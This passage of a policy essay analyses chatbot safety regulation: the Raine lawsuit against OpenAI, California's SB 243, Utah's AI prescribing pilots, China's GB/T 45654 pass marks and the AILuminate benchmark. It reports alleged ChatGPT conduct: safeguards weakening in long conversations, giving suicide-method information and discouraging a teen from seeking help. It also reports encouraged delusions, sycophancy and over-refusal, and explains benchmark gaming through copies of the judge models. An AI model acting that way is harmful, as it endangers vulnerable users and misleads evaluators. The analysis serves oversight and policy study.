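More than four in ten of the people the system flagged would be flagged wrongly. OpenAI makes the same point by comparison with medicine, where even an accurate test for a rare disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If the system only displayed a helpline number, 800,000 false alarms a week would be a minor nuisance. If it ended the conversation, it would cut off nurses, novelists and bereaved relatives, and could leave a suicidal person alone at a dangerous moment. A system that called the police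 would need to be far more accurate.

Under a narrower alternative, ChatGPT would keep talking to a user who has disclosed suicidal thoughts but refuse to give any information about methods, even if the user later says it is for a story. This would inconvenience a few writers. It would require no new science, since ChatGPT already refused many dangerous requests, but OpenAI would have to make the refusal hold throughout a long conversation. If the conversations happened as the Raines allege, this alternative is their strongest argument under the second test, because the original design has almost no benefit in such a case.

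OpenAI's later improvements may also help the family. To avoid discouraging repairs, US courts often bar plaintiffs from using a later repair as proof of an earlier fault. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's highest court allowed such evidence in strict liability cases. A jury might therefore hear about the October 2025 update and the parental controls. OpenAI could reply that the update used a newer model and months of clinicians' work, neither of which it had when it released GPT-4o. That reply is reasonable for the update as a whole, but much less so for the refusal to discuss methods.

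### The case for OpenAI

In January 2026, Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, responded to an X post linking ChatGPT to nine deaths by telling people not to let their loved ones use it. Altman replied that almost a billion people used ChatGPT and that some of them might be in very fragile mental states. He said that it was hard to protect those people while letting everyone else benefit, and that Musk sometimes complained that ChatGPT was too restrictive and sometimes that it was too relaxed. He then pointed to more than 50 deaths in crashes related to Autopilot, the driver-assistance system made by Musk's company Tesla.

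The remark about Tesla is a good answer to Musk, but it does nothing to show that ChatGPT's own risk is acceptable. The rest of Altman's reply contains a serious argument, and it becomes stronger with some numbers. The World Health Organization estimates that about nine in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's users were typical of the world population, the expected number of suicides among 800 million of them would be:

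800,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 72,000 a year, or about 1,400 a week

These deaths would occur even if ChatGPT had no effect. Many of the people who died would have told it about their distress, as others tell friends or type it into a search engine. Reporters and lawyers could therefore keep finding terrible conversations that were followed by a death.

ChatGPT may also save lives. If it lowered the suicide rate among its users by 1%, it would prevent about 720 deaths a year. Prevented deaths don't lead to lawsuits, and most would go unnoticed even by the people involved. Someone who is ashamed to tell a friend, or cannot afford a therapist, may confide in a chatbot. A developer could reduce its legal risk by making the chatbot give such users a crisis line number and end the conversation, but that might leave them without support or lead them to a chatbot with fewer safeguards.

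Human helpers also fail, often without blame. A parent may miss signs of distress, and a good doctor may misjudge a patient. OpenAI's clinicians disagreed on about a quarter of the replies they rated. On this view, it is unfair to compare ChatGPT's worst conversations with an ideal helper, and a company that measures its failures and improves should not be treated worse than one that never checked.

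The argument is persuasive against anyone who treats a single death as proof that ChatGPT should not be on sale. Its weakness is that the same calculation works in the other direction. If ChatGPT raised the suicide rate among its users by 1%, it would cause about 720 extra deaths a year, which would be just as hard to notice in national statistics. With so many users, some tragedies are inevitable, but any avoidable fault is also more deadly, so the developer has more reason to look for such faults before release.

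### What the plaintiffs ask for

Most of the plaintiffs do not demand perfection. The Raines' complaint about one-off prompts concerns a specific omission that OpenAI could have corrected with ordinary methods. Testers or a simulated user could have held long conversations that moved from homework to despair, to check whether the safeguards still worked at the end. In October 2025 OpenAI described a test much like this, using long conversations chosen because the model was likely to fail them, and estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in such conversations.

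Before it released GPT-4o, OpenAI had good reason to test whether safeguards weakened in long conversations. Bing Chat, which ran on an OpenAI model, had become hostile in such conversations in 2023. That did not show that GPT-4o would give a suicidal teenager dangerous information, but it suggested that other safeguards might also weaken in the same conditions.

Some of the demands go further. Automatically ending every conversation about suicide methods would require either a near-perfect detector or refusing many legitimate requests. Idaho's complaint, quoted by Fortune, lists a "plausible threat of civilizational collapse" among the harms, which testing replies to distressed users could not address. OpenAI can fairly object to both, but those objections don't answer the complaint about long conversations.

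Another reply to Altman is that benefits to many people do not compensate the few who are harmed. Helping a student with an essay does nothing for Adam Raine's parents. HSE argues for absolute limits on risk on the same grounds. The people harmed may also have been the least able to judge the risk, and some never accepted it. For example, one of the coordinated suits comes from the estate of a woman whose son killed her, allegedly after ChatGPT had encouraged his delusions.

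Taken literally, this principle would also forbid vaccines, which harm a few people for the benefit of many and which hardly anyone wants to ban. Society expects suppliers to remove the dangers they reasonably can, and often compensates the people who are still injured. For example, the United States has a public fund that pays for vaccine injuries without requiring proof that a manufacturer was careless.

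Strict liability does something similar. If a court ordered OpenAI to pay a family, OpenAI could keep selling ChatGPT and spread the cost over its customers, so that the people who benefit would pay for the harm. The fairness argument is therefore much stronger as a defence against blame than as a reason not to compensate anyone. Defenders of the argument can best reply that a family may sue over a harmful answer, but someone who needed help and received a refusal almost never will. A developer that responds only to lawsuits will therefore make its chatbot too cautious. Courts can reduce this problem by taking over-refusal seriously when they compare designs, as the risk and utility test allows.

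The plaintiffs also say that internal warnings made the harm foreseeable. In the Tech Justice Law complaint, Carrier quotes a warning that OpenAI's safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Altman's admission that the company had more to do. Jan Leike, who had led some of OpenAI's long-term safety research, published the warning four days after the launch of GPT-4o. His criticism was general and did not mention suicidal users. It supports a claim that OpenAI was neglecting safety, but it is weak evidence that managers knew about this danger when they approved the model.

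A test result or message from before the launch that described the particular fault would be better evidence. The coordinated cases may produce some, because plaintiffs can demand internal documents. The puzzling emails that Altman received from users in March 2025 are a partial example for the period just before Adam's death, but they concerned attachment and delusion more than suicide. For now, OpenAI's routine tests on self-harm are the clearest sign that it foresaw the general risk.

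### Hindsight and causation

Anyone who reads Adam's conversations knows how they ended, and this makes the warning signs look more obvious. In an experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995), people judged whether a city should have paid for a precaution against flooding. About a quarter of those who considered the decision in advance thought the precaution was necessary. More than half of those who heard that a flood had since happened thought so, even though they were told to ignore the outcome.

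Jurors will face the same difficulty, and it will be harder for them because a complaint leaves out most of the conversations about biology and driving lessons. A developer has to find the dangerous exchanges among billions of messages, many from people who express despair and recover. A fair jury should therefore ask what OpenAI could have known before the release, and what the downsides would have been of acting on it for every user who looked similar.

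The argument that the danger was clear only in hindsight is weaker if the system detected it at the time. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, Adam asked ChatGPT a month before his death whether it would consider him suicidal, and it replied that he was describing suicidal ideation. OpenAI's count of more than 100 referrals also suggests that ChatGPT detected the risk. If both are accurate, the alleged fault was in how it then responded, which a tester could have checked without knowing anything about Adam.

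California law also lets jurors use hindsight when they weigh the risks and benefits of a product's design. The court accepted this in *Barker* because those jurors are judging the product, not the manufacturer's behaviour. In a negligence case, by contrast, the jury must judge a company's conduct by what it knew or should have known. Hindsight is reasonable for deciding who should pay, but it is a poor way to decide whether the original release was irresponsible, so a future verdict against OpenAI would not necessarily show that it was.

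Causation may be harder to prove than a defect. The Raines need to show that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in Adam's death, though not necessarily the only one. Suicide usually has several causes, and US courts have traditionally tended to treat it as an independent act that breaks the causal link to anyone else's earlier conduct. Adam had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, which supports OpenAI's defence but does not decide the case, because a vulnerable person can still be pushed closer to suicide.

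The jury would have to decide what Adam would have done without ChatGPT, or with a safer version. He might have found the same information elsewhere, but he might also have told his mother or left the sign he hoped somebody would find. The allegation that ChatGPT discouraged him from doing so therefore matters more to causation than the allegation that it gave him facts, because a website would not have talked him out of getting help.

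A hundred suggestions to seek help are evidence that the safeguards worked some of the time, but one persuasive message to the contrary could matter more than all of them. To weigh the two, jurors would need to see the whole record in order, and probably to hear from psychiatrists who had not chosen the excerpts.

Plaintiffs must prove causation to win compensation, but a developer's duty to test does not depend on it. If a jury found that Adam would have died anyway, OpenAI would owe his parents nothing under these claims, but a model that gave a child the alleged replies would still have had a fault worth fixing before release.

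### What SB 243 requires before a chatbot may operate

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. The law exempts bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service, and some bots in video games and voice-activated speakers. The definition depends on what a system can do, so a general chatbot with a memory and a friendly manner could fall within it even if its developer sells it as a tool for work.

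Under the law, an operator may let a companion chatbot engage with users only if the operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline, and the operator must publish details of the protocol online. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must also make clear that it is not one.

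Further duties apply if the operator knows that a user is a minor. It must tell the user that they are talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images and suggestions. An operator that does not check ages may therefore avoid these duties for many of its younger users.

The law requires an operator to have the protocol before release, but it does not require the operator to show before launch that its safeguards work in long conversations or fail less often than a fixed rate. OpenAI says ChatGPT referred Adam Raine to help more than 100 times, so the referral requirement alone would probably not have changed what happened to him. The wider duty to prevent harmful content might have, depending on how strictly a court interprets it.

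From July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued and what protocols they have for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. They do not have to report how often their chatbots gave harmful replies. A person injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal costs and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

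## Utah's prescribing pilots: oversight reduced in numbered stages

California's SB 243 lets an operator launch a companion chatbot once it has a protocol for suicidal users. Utah requires more in two medical pilots, where an AI system may prescribe only under an agreement with the state, and physicians check less of its work with each numbered stage.

Doctronic's system has renewed existing prescriptions since January 2026. Nolla Health's system began issuing new prescriptions for acne on 5 October. Doctronic's patients answer a chatbot's questions, while Nolla's fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles. Nolla's app is therefore less like a conversational AI, but the company has announced more precise rules for moving between stages.

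### The waiver and its conditions

Utah normally requires a licence to practise medicine. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can relax such rules for one product for a limited time. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it must work with the agency that regulates the industry, which for both pilots is the Division of Professional Licensing.

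The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out Doctronic's terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. The Division promises that for 12 months it will not punish Doctronic for letting unlicensed software authorise prescription renewals. It also relaxes some telehealth rules and protects physicians named on the prescriptions who never deal with the patient. Patients can still sue, and federal law still applies.

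Each month Doctronic must report how many requests its system accepted and refused, how often physicians agreed, and what users complained about. It must also report any adverse health outcome it becomes aware of, but a patient who has a bad reaction may go to hospital without telling Doctronic. The state or the company can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, and Doctronic then loses its protection from licensing law. The 2025 version of the statute, on FindLaw as *Regulatory mitigation agreements*, also lets the state immediately remove a participant that breaks the terms.

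The state tightened its liability condition after its experience with Doctronic. The company's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. Nolla's contract, the office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids such disclaimers from the start, so Nolla cannot use its terms of service to pass the residual risk to patients.

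### The drugs and the stages

| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| May prescribe | Renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days, from a list of about 190 drugs | New prescriptions and refills of acne treatments applied to the skin, for adults |
| May not prescribe | New drugs, changes of treatment, controlled substances, injections | Oral drugs, or anything for severe acne |
| Stage one | A physician approves every renewal for the first 250 patients | Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients |
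| Stage two | Physicians review every decision afterwards for the next 1,000 patients | A physician reviews every decision afterwards, up to 500 patients |
| Stage three | Physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month | A physician reviews a sample |
| Condition for moving on | "Consistent safety", with no published pass mark | 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, written state approval |

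Before renewing a prescription, Doctronic's system verifies the patient's identity, reads a photograph of the pill bottle or label and checks a national database of prescriptions. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. It refers unclear or complicated cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for one. Nolla's system can only choose from treatment plans approved in advance, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

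Published accounts of Nolla's stages differ. ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews in stage two and a weekly sample in stage three. *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (Lund, 2026) quotes an announcement in which the company promises reviews at least weekly in stage two and, in stage three, a 10% sample each month plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a physician. It also says that two physicians independently approve each prescription in stage one. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, spoke of the "next" 500 or so patients, which would put the end of stage two at about the 600th patient instead of the 500th.

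A more important disagreement about Doctronic is over how many renewals get prior review in stage one. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes prior review of the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, whereas the signed agreement refers to the first 250 patients in total. With about 190 drugs on the list, 250 patients with one renewal each would average fewer than two per drug. Stage one could end before the system had renewed some of the riskier drugs, so counting by class would be much safer.

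### What a few hundred clean cases can prove

If no harm occurs in n cases, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is about 3/n, by the rule of three. The last column below gives the chance of observing no harm in a trial even if the true rate were one in 10,000.

| Patients without a harm | Upper bound on the harm rate | Chance of a clean trial at one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, stage one) | 3% | 99% |
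| 250 (Doctronic, stage one) | 1.2% | 98% |
| 500 (Nolla, stages one and two) | 0.6% | 95% |
| 1,250 (Doctronic, stages one and two) | 0.24% | 88% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |

Nolla would need 30,000 patients without a serious adverse event to rule out a harm rate of one in 10,000, and it will have only 500 when sampling begins. Its requirement of no serious adverse events would stop a system that often hurts people, but one that seriously harmed one patient in 10,000 would pass 95% of the time.

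Sampling makes rare errors even harder to find. If physicians read 10% of prescriptions, Nolla would have to issue 300,000 for them to read 30,000. The extra review of every reported side effect helps only if the patient notices and reports the problem.

The 95% agreement requirement is more informative, because disagreements are common enough to count. But 100 cases is still a small sample, and a system that scored exactly 95 could have a true disagreement rate of about 10%. A good system could also fail by chance. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in earlier cases. If the true rate were 96%, the system would still score below 95 about one time in five. A larger first stage would be safer for patients and fairer to the developer of a good system.

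Fadul told KSL that the company had also tested the system on more than 10,000 cases before launch. That is a much larger number, but those cases could show a low rate of harm only if someone had followed the patients and recorded what happened to them. A physician who agrees with a recommendation when it is made cannot know whether the patient will react badly to it.

### Why the drug list matters

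An upper bound of 0.6% allows for as many as 60 harms among the next 10,000 patients. Many people would accept that risk for quick, cheap treatment if the harm is a rash that clears up when the patient stops using a cream, but nobody should accept it if the harm is bleeding in the brain. A short list of mild drugs makes a small trial more defensible because it limits how bad an undetected harm can be, although it doesn't make the trial better at detecting harm.

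Nolla's limits sensibly exclude oral drugs, which rules out isotretinoin, a treatment for severe acne that can cause serious birth defects. The system could still mistake another skin disease for acne, which could be dangerous even if the drug it prescribed were mild. The weekly check-ins may catch some of these mistakes, because Nolla refers patients who are not improving to a clinician.

Doctronic's list is harder to defend, even for renewals, where a clinician has already chosen the drug and the patient has already taken it. The signed list included the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, as well as flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing flecainide. It also wanted patients on blood thinners to have current laboratory results on file and to answer questions about bleeding before each refill. Any worrying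 answer would go to a physician.

These proposals weaken another argument in the same memorandum. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full medical records but not require it, partly because the drug list already left out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the office was asking for laboratory results for several drugs still on the list, so some patients evidently did need the kind of information a full record contains.

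The office also argued that requiring full records would unfairly hold Doctronic to a standard that several existing services do not meet. In an emergency, Utah pharmacists can already refill some prescriptions from the dispensing record alone, and busy clinics often approve renewals with little individual review. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a strict rule could exclude many of the people whom the pilot might help most. This is a good argument against demanding perfect information, but the office conceded that the comparison was incomplete, because a pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face and an emergency doctor can examine them. It also acknowledged that a patient's history matters most in treating long-term conditions, which are what the pilot covers.

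### Approval before and review afterwards

A physician who approves a prescription in advance can stop a mistake from reaching the patient, while one who reads it a week later can only shorten the time the patient takes the wrong drug. Suppose, using invented rates, that 10 of every 1,000 prescriptions are wrong and physicians notice nine of every ten errors they see. If physicians reviewed all 1,000 in advance, about one error would reach a patient, compared with all 10 if they reviewed them a week later.

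| Type of review | Wrong prescriptions that reach patients | Errors found later |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every case in advance | 1 | 0 |
| Review of every case afterwards | 10 | 9 |
| Review of a 10% sample afterwards | 10 | About 1 |

Moving from stage one to stage two therefore exposes patients to ten times as many errors, even though physicians read the same number of cases. A few days' delay in correcting a mistake will seldom matter for a face cream, but a mistake with a blood thinner may harm the patient before a physician reviews it.

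Review afterwards still provides useful evidence, and in one respect better evidence than stage one does. In stage one, patients receive only what the system and a physician both support, so a clean record shows that the two are safe together but much less about whether the system is safe alone. The rate at which physicians agree with the system is a better guide to how it would perform without them. But reviewers who approve hundreds of routine cases may start agreeing out of habit, which would inflate that rate. Nolla's use of two independent physicians should help, but they are not independent of the company, since Fadul is both its adviser and one of the physicians overseeing the pilot. The state could ask outside physicians to recheck some of the cases.

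### The medical board's objection and the results so far

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it had started. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed a letter on 20 April urging the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that every refill requires clinical judgment about doses, side effects and whether the drug still works, and that patients who keep refilling prescriptions without that judgment may spend years on outdated treatment.

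The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) stated that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. It invited the board to examine the pilot's data and future proposals. The reply is a good answer to the demand for an immediate suspension, since physician approval still protected patients in stage one, but it does not settle whether stages two and three would be safe.

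The board was also right that the state should have consulted it earlier. The proposals to remove flecainide and add checks for blood thinners came 16 days after the board's letter. The office acknowledged that members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had publicly raised concerns about drugs on the list. A competent reviewer could have foreseen those dangers before launch. The office's director, Zach Boyd, told KSL that medical board members had helped develop the Nolla pilot.

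Robert Steinbrook of the consumer group Public Citizen, quoted in *AI starts autonomously writing prescription refills in Utah*, called the renewal pilot "a dangerous first step toward more autonomous medical practice". Drug Topics (2026) quoted a complaint that Doctronic's system cannot measure the blood pressure of someone renewing a blood pressure drug, though a pharmacist can. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive only its own rules. Nolla's system may count as a medical device that needs federal approval.

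The companies emphasise access. Nolla charges $4.99 a month and promises a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that failure to take medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. That is a good reason to make renewals easier, but people also skip medicines because of cost, side effects or forgetfulness. Doctronic would have to show how many missed doses the pilot prevents before it could weigh that benefit against the risk.

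About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published an update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic had rated its system's disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risks at worst. Outside testers had found weaknesses a hostile user might exploit, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The pilot was still in stage one, and the office had no robust evidence of benefits. The update did not give the number of patients or the agreement rate, so readers could not calculate even a rough upper bound on the risk.

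Nolla has had less time. It said stage one would last at least four weeks and stage two at least eight, so it cannot start sampling before 28 December 2026.

### What a general chatbot could copy

The developer of a general chatbot could copy most of Utah's procedure. It could set a pass mark for each stage in advance, let an outside body refuse the next stage, report failures every month and stop disclaiming liability for harm. None of these steps depends on the product being medical. The developer could also apply the stages to one new feature, such as memory or advice about medicines, instead of the whole chatbot.

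Sampling is more feasible than it sounds if the developer concentrates on risky conversations. OpenAI estimated that 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning. If each had one such conversation, a 10% sample would be 120,000 a week. If each reviewer read 100 a day, five days a week, OpenAI would need 240 reviewers. It could afford them, but it would have to tell users that strangers might read some of their most private messages.

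Approval in advance requires a narrow task. An acne patient can wait for a physician to check a prescription, but a chatbot user expects an answer in seconds. Nolla's system also picks from a short list of treatments, so physicians can say whether they agree with its choice. A general chatbot can write almost anything, and OpenAI's clinicians disagreed about roughly a quarter of the replies they rated. A developer can restrict its chatbot to approved answers on a few dangerous subjects, but each added restriction makes the chatbot less useful for unusual questions.

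Utah also has power over these companies because prescribing requires a medical licence. Doctronic and Nolla needed the state's permission to prescribe, so they agreed to submit reports, proceed in stages and risk cancellation. The developer of a general chatbot needs no such licence to launch, so a state has no equivalent waiver to grant or withdraw.

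## Minimum tests with a pass mark: China's national standard and the AILuminate benchmark

China has a power over general chatbots much like Utah's over prescribing systems, since providers must file a chatbot with the authorities if it could influence public opinion. Its national standard for generative AI also includes a pass mark, the score a system must reach on a set test before its provider may offer it. MLCommons, an industry nonprofit, runs a voluntary alternative called AILuminate, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing systems) that grades chatbots from Poor to Excellent.

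### China's 90% rule

The Chinese standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a full translation as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard applies to anyone who provides generative AI to the public, but mainly targets services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. The "T" in its number marks it as recommended, not compulsory, but providers can hardly ignore it because one of its stated purposes is to support the official filing process.

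*China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) explains why Chinese regulators rely on such standards. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI required companies to uphold "Core Socialist Values" but gave them no benchmark or test procedure. A technical committee supplied both several months later, and its document became the basis of the national standard.

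The standard lists 31 types of risk. Eight concern content that violates socialist core values, such as content that incites people to overthrow the state or promotes terrorism, pornography or harmful falsehoods. Nine are forms of discrimination, and five are commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property. Seven concern other people's rights, including their physical or mental health, privacy and reputation. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful content, apply to services with higher safety needs, such as medical information and psychological counselling.

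A provider must ensure that at least 90% of its model's sampled output contains none of the 31 risks. The model must also refuse questions that are obviously extreme or trying to draw out illegal content, and answer all others. Few governments have set a number like this. The EU's testing duties let providers define their own thresholds, and the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary.

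Appendix B of the standard gives reference methods for checking compliance. The provider builds three banks of questions, updates them at least once a month and tests the model on random samples.

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of replies | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
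| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The limit on over-refusal is one of the standard's best features, because without it a chatbot could pass by refusing everything. The questions the model should answer must cover China's political system, history, culture and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health, so a chatbot can't pass if it refuses every question on a sensitive subject. But the question bank need not include questions from people in distress, who may suffer most from an unnecessary refusal.

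### Political content and user safety in one score

The 90% pass mark is an average over all 31 risks, and the question bank gives some of them much more weight than others. It must contain at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups, which cover socialist values and discrimination, but only 20 for each of the others, including harm to physical or mental health.

A provider could therefore have 20 health questions in a bank of 2,000, and a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of them. If the chatbot gave dangerous answers to all ten and passed every other question, it would score 99%.

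The standard requires at least 150 questions in total on the three most plainly political risks: subversion, separatism, and harm to national security or the national image. About 75 of these would appear in the same sample. A chatbot that failed them all would lose 7.5 percentage points and could lose only 2.5 more on every other kind of failure before falling below 90%. A provider trying to reach that mark would gain more from censoring political answers than from improving its chatbot's replies to suicidal users. Readers could not tell from a published score of 92% which of the two the provider had done.

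People outside China would also regard some of the forbidden political content as ordinary free speech. A chatbot's failure rate on this test is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous it is, even if the provider tests it honestly. The bank of questions to refuse has a similar gap. It is only required to cover the first two groups of risks, so it can leave out requests for suicide methods.

### The precision of a score

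Suppose a chatbot gives 900 acceptable replies to 1,000 questions. The standard error of that 90% score is:

√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.0095, or 0.95 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side, from roughly 88% to 92%. The chatbot's true pass rate on questions of this kind could therefore be somewhat below the required 90%.

The sample is still large enough to be useful. A chatbot with a true pass rate of 88% would reach 900 only about 3% of the time, while one with a true rate of 92% would reach it more than 99% of the time. A chatbot at exactly 90% would pass about half the time. But Appendix B sets no limit on the number of attempts. With 20 independent samples, the 88% chatbot would have about a 44% chance of passing at least once. A regulator should therefore ask to see the failed attempts too.

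A stricter regulator could require the whole interval to lie above 90%, which would take at least 918 acceptable replies. This would reduce the risk to users that a chatbot below 90% passes by chance, but it would also fail many chatbots just above 90%. One with a true rate of 91% would pass only about one time in five, though its developer could improve those odds by testing on more questions.

### Hostile questions and ordinary use

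Testers choose these questions because they are likely to draw out a bad reply, while most people ask about recipes or homework. As with OpenAI's deliberately difficult test conversations, a 10% failure rate therefore does not mean that one in ten ordinary conversations goes wrong.

To estimate the failure rate in ordinary use, a developer has to know how often people ask each kind of question. Suppose that one question in 1,000 resembles those in the test and that the chatbot fails 10% of these. Suppose it also fails one in 10,000 of the rest. With these invented figures, the overall failure rate is:

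0.001 × 10% + 0.999 × 0.01% ≈ 0.02%, or one in 5,000

About half of these failures would come from ordinary questions that the test left out, so a developer that worked only on hostile questions could not remove them.

The rate on hostile questions isn't a safe upper limit either, because some real conversations are more dangerous than the test, especially if a vulnerable person talks to the chatbot for hours. OpenAI's method of replaying recent conversations with a new model gives a much better estimate of how common a fault will be. A hostile test is better at finding faults too rare to appear in such a sample, so a developer needs both.

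### Assessments for human-like chatbots

Since 15 July 2026, China has had additional rules for chatbots that simulate a human personality and provide continuing emotional interaction. The rules cover AI companions and virtual partners, but exclude customer service, work assistants, education and ordinary question answering that involve no continuing emotional interaction. A provider must assess the service's safety and send a report to the provincial internet regulator before launching it or adding such features to an existing service, according to *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

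The provider must repeat the assessment when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, and when new technology significantly changes the service. The report must cover training data, complaints, users' ages and how long they use the service, protection for children and elderly people, and how the provider identifies and responds to users in extreme situations. App stores must check that a provider has completed the assessment before listing its app.

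The user thresholds add a check between stages of growth, which most of the chatbot launches in earlier sections lacked. They are also sensibly placed, because a developer would have some real failures to examine by then. At the invented failure rates in the first section, a service that grew from 10,000 to 100,000 users would go from one failure every ten weeks to one a week. However, the developer of a product that grew as fast as ChatGPT would have little time to examine them.

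The rules also address sycophancy, which few safety tests did when OpenAI released its April 2025 update. They forbid providers from catering excessively to users or encouraging emotional dependence. If a provider detects that a user intends suicide or self-harm, it must intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact. The draft had required a human to take over the conversation. Singer and Sheehan cite the scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make things worse.

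None of these assessments has a published pass mark. A provider has to describe how it responds to a suicidal user, but no rule sets how often the response must work. A technical standard may eventually set pass marks, as happened with the 2023 regulation. Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which helped draft GB/T 45654, said in Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) that supporting standards still needed work.

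It is hard to decide when a general chatbot becomes an emotional companion. Singer and Sheehan describe three criteria proposed by Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps draft Chinese standards: the system is actively recognising emotions, the results affect its replies, and it uses a "structured empathetic style". A conversation that met two of these would fall under the rules. This approach would cover a work assistant that began to comfort a lonely user, but the provider would have to monitor users' emotions more closely to apply it.

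### AILuminate's hidden prompts and automated judges

AILuminate is closer to what most people outside China mean by a safety test. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, list 12 categories of hazard:

- violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons such as nerve gas
- nonviolent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate and privacy
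- sexual content, and specialised advice on health, law, finance or elections

MLCommons still calls the current safety benchmark version 1.0, although it added French in version 1.1 in February 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025).

In each language, the benchmark has 12,000 practice prompts, which developers can use to find problems, and another 12,000 that MLCommons keeps secret for official tests. Each set has 1,000 prompts per hazard. Some imitate a malicious or vulnerable person asking directly for something harmful. Others imitate someone who knows a little about chatbots' safeguards and gives a false excuse, such as being a safety researcher. The benchmark does not include expert attackers, and every test conversation is a single prompt and reply.

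Several language models then judge the replies together. MLCommons uses more than one because a single judge might favour its own developer's chatbots. Human raters labelled sample replies to train some of the judges, and people also check a small share of the results. MLCommons does not reveal which models it uses, because a developer with copies of the judges could use them to filter its chatbot's replies and get a perfect score without having a perfectly safe chatbot.

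Ghosh and colleagues tuned the jury to avoid missing harmful replies, and accepted that it would wrongly flag many harmless ones. This is a reasonable choice for finding faults, but it makes the scores less accurate.

AILuminate's rules for judging replies have two larger weaknesses. First, for specialised advice, the jury checks only whether the chatbot included a disclaimer, not whether the advice was correct. A chatbot that gave a fatally wrong drug dose but suggested asking a doctor would pass. Second, the score counts only harmful replies, so it does not penalise over-refusal. In principle, a chatbot that refused all 12,000 prompts would earn the top grade. The Chinese standard handles over-refusal better.

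The early results in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* cover systems that are now old. Claude 3.5 Sonnet received a grade of Very Good, GPT-4o received Good, and OLMo 7b, a small open model, received Poor. Mistral Large rose from Fair to Good with its developer's output filter on, so a grade for a model alone may not apply to the product that people use.

GPT-4o's grade is the most instructive because families later sued OpenAI over suicides that allegedly followed long conversations with that model. The grade is compatible with these allegations because MLCommons tested GPT-4o through its API rather than in ChatGPT, and the overall grade combines results for all 12 hazards. More importantly, a test with one prompt and one reply cannot show whether safeguards weaken after months of conversation.

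### Absolute and relative pass marks

A pass mark can be absolute, meaning a fixed number such as China's 90%, or relative to how other systems perform. AILuminate uses an absolute mark for its top grade, Excellent, which allows at most 0.1% of replies to be harmful. Its other grades are relative, based on a chatbot's rate of harmful replies divided by that of a reference system.

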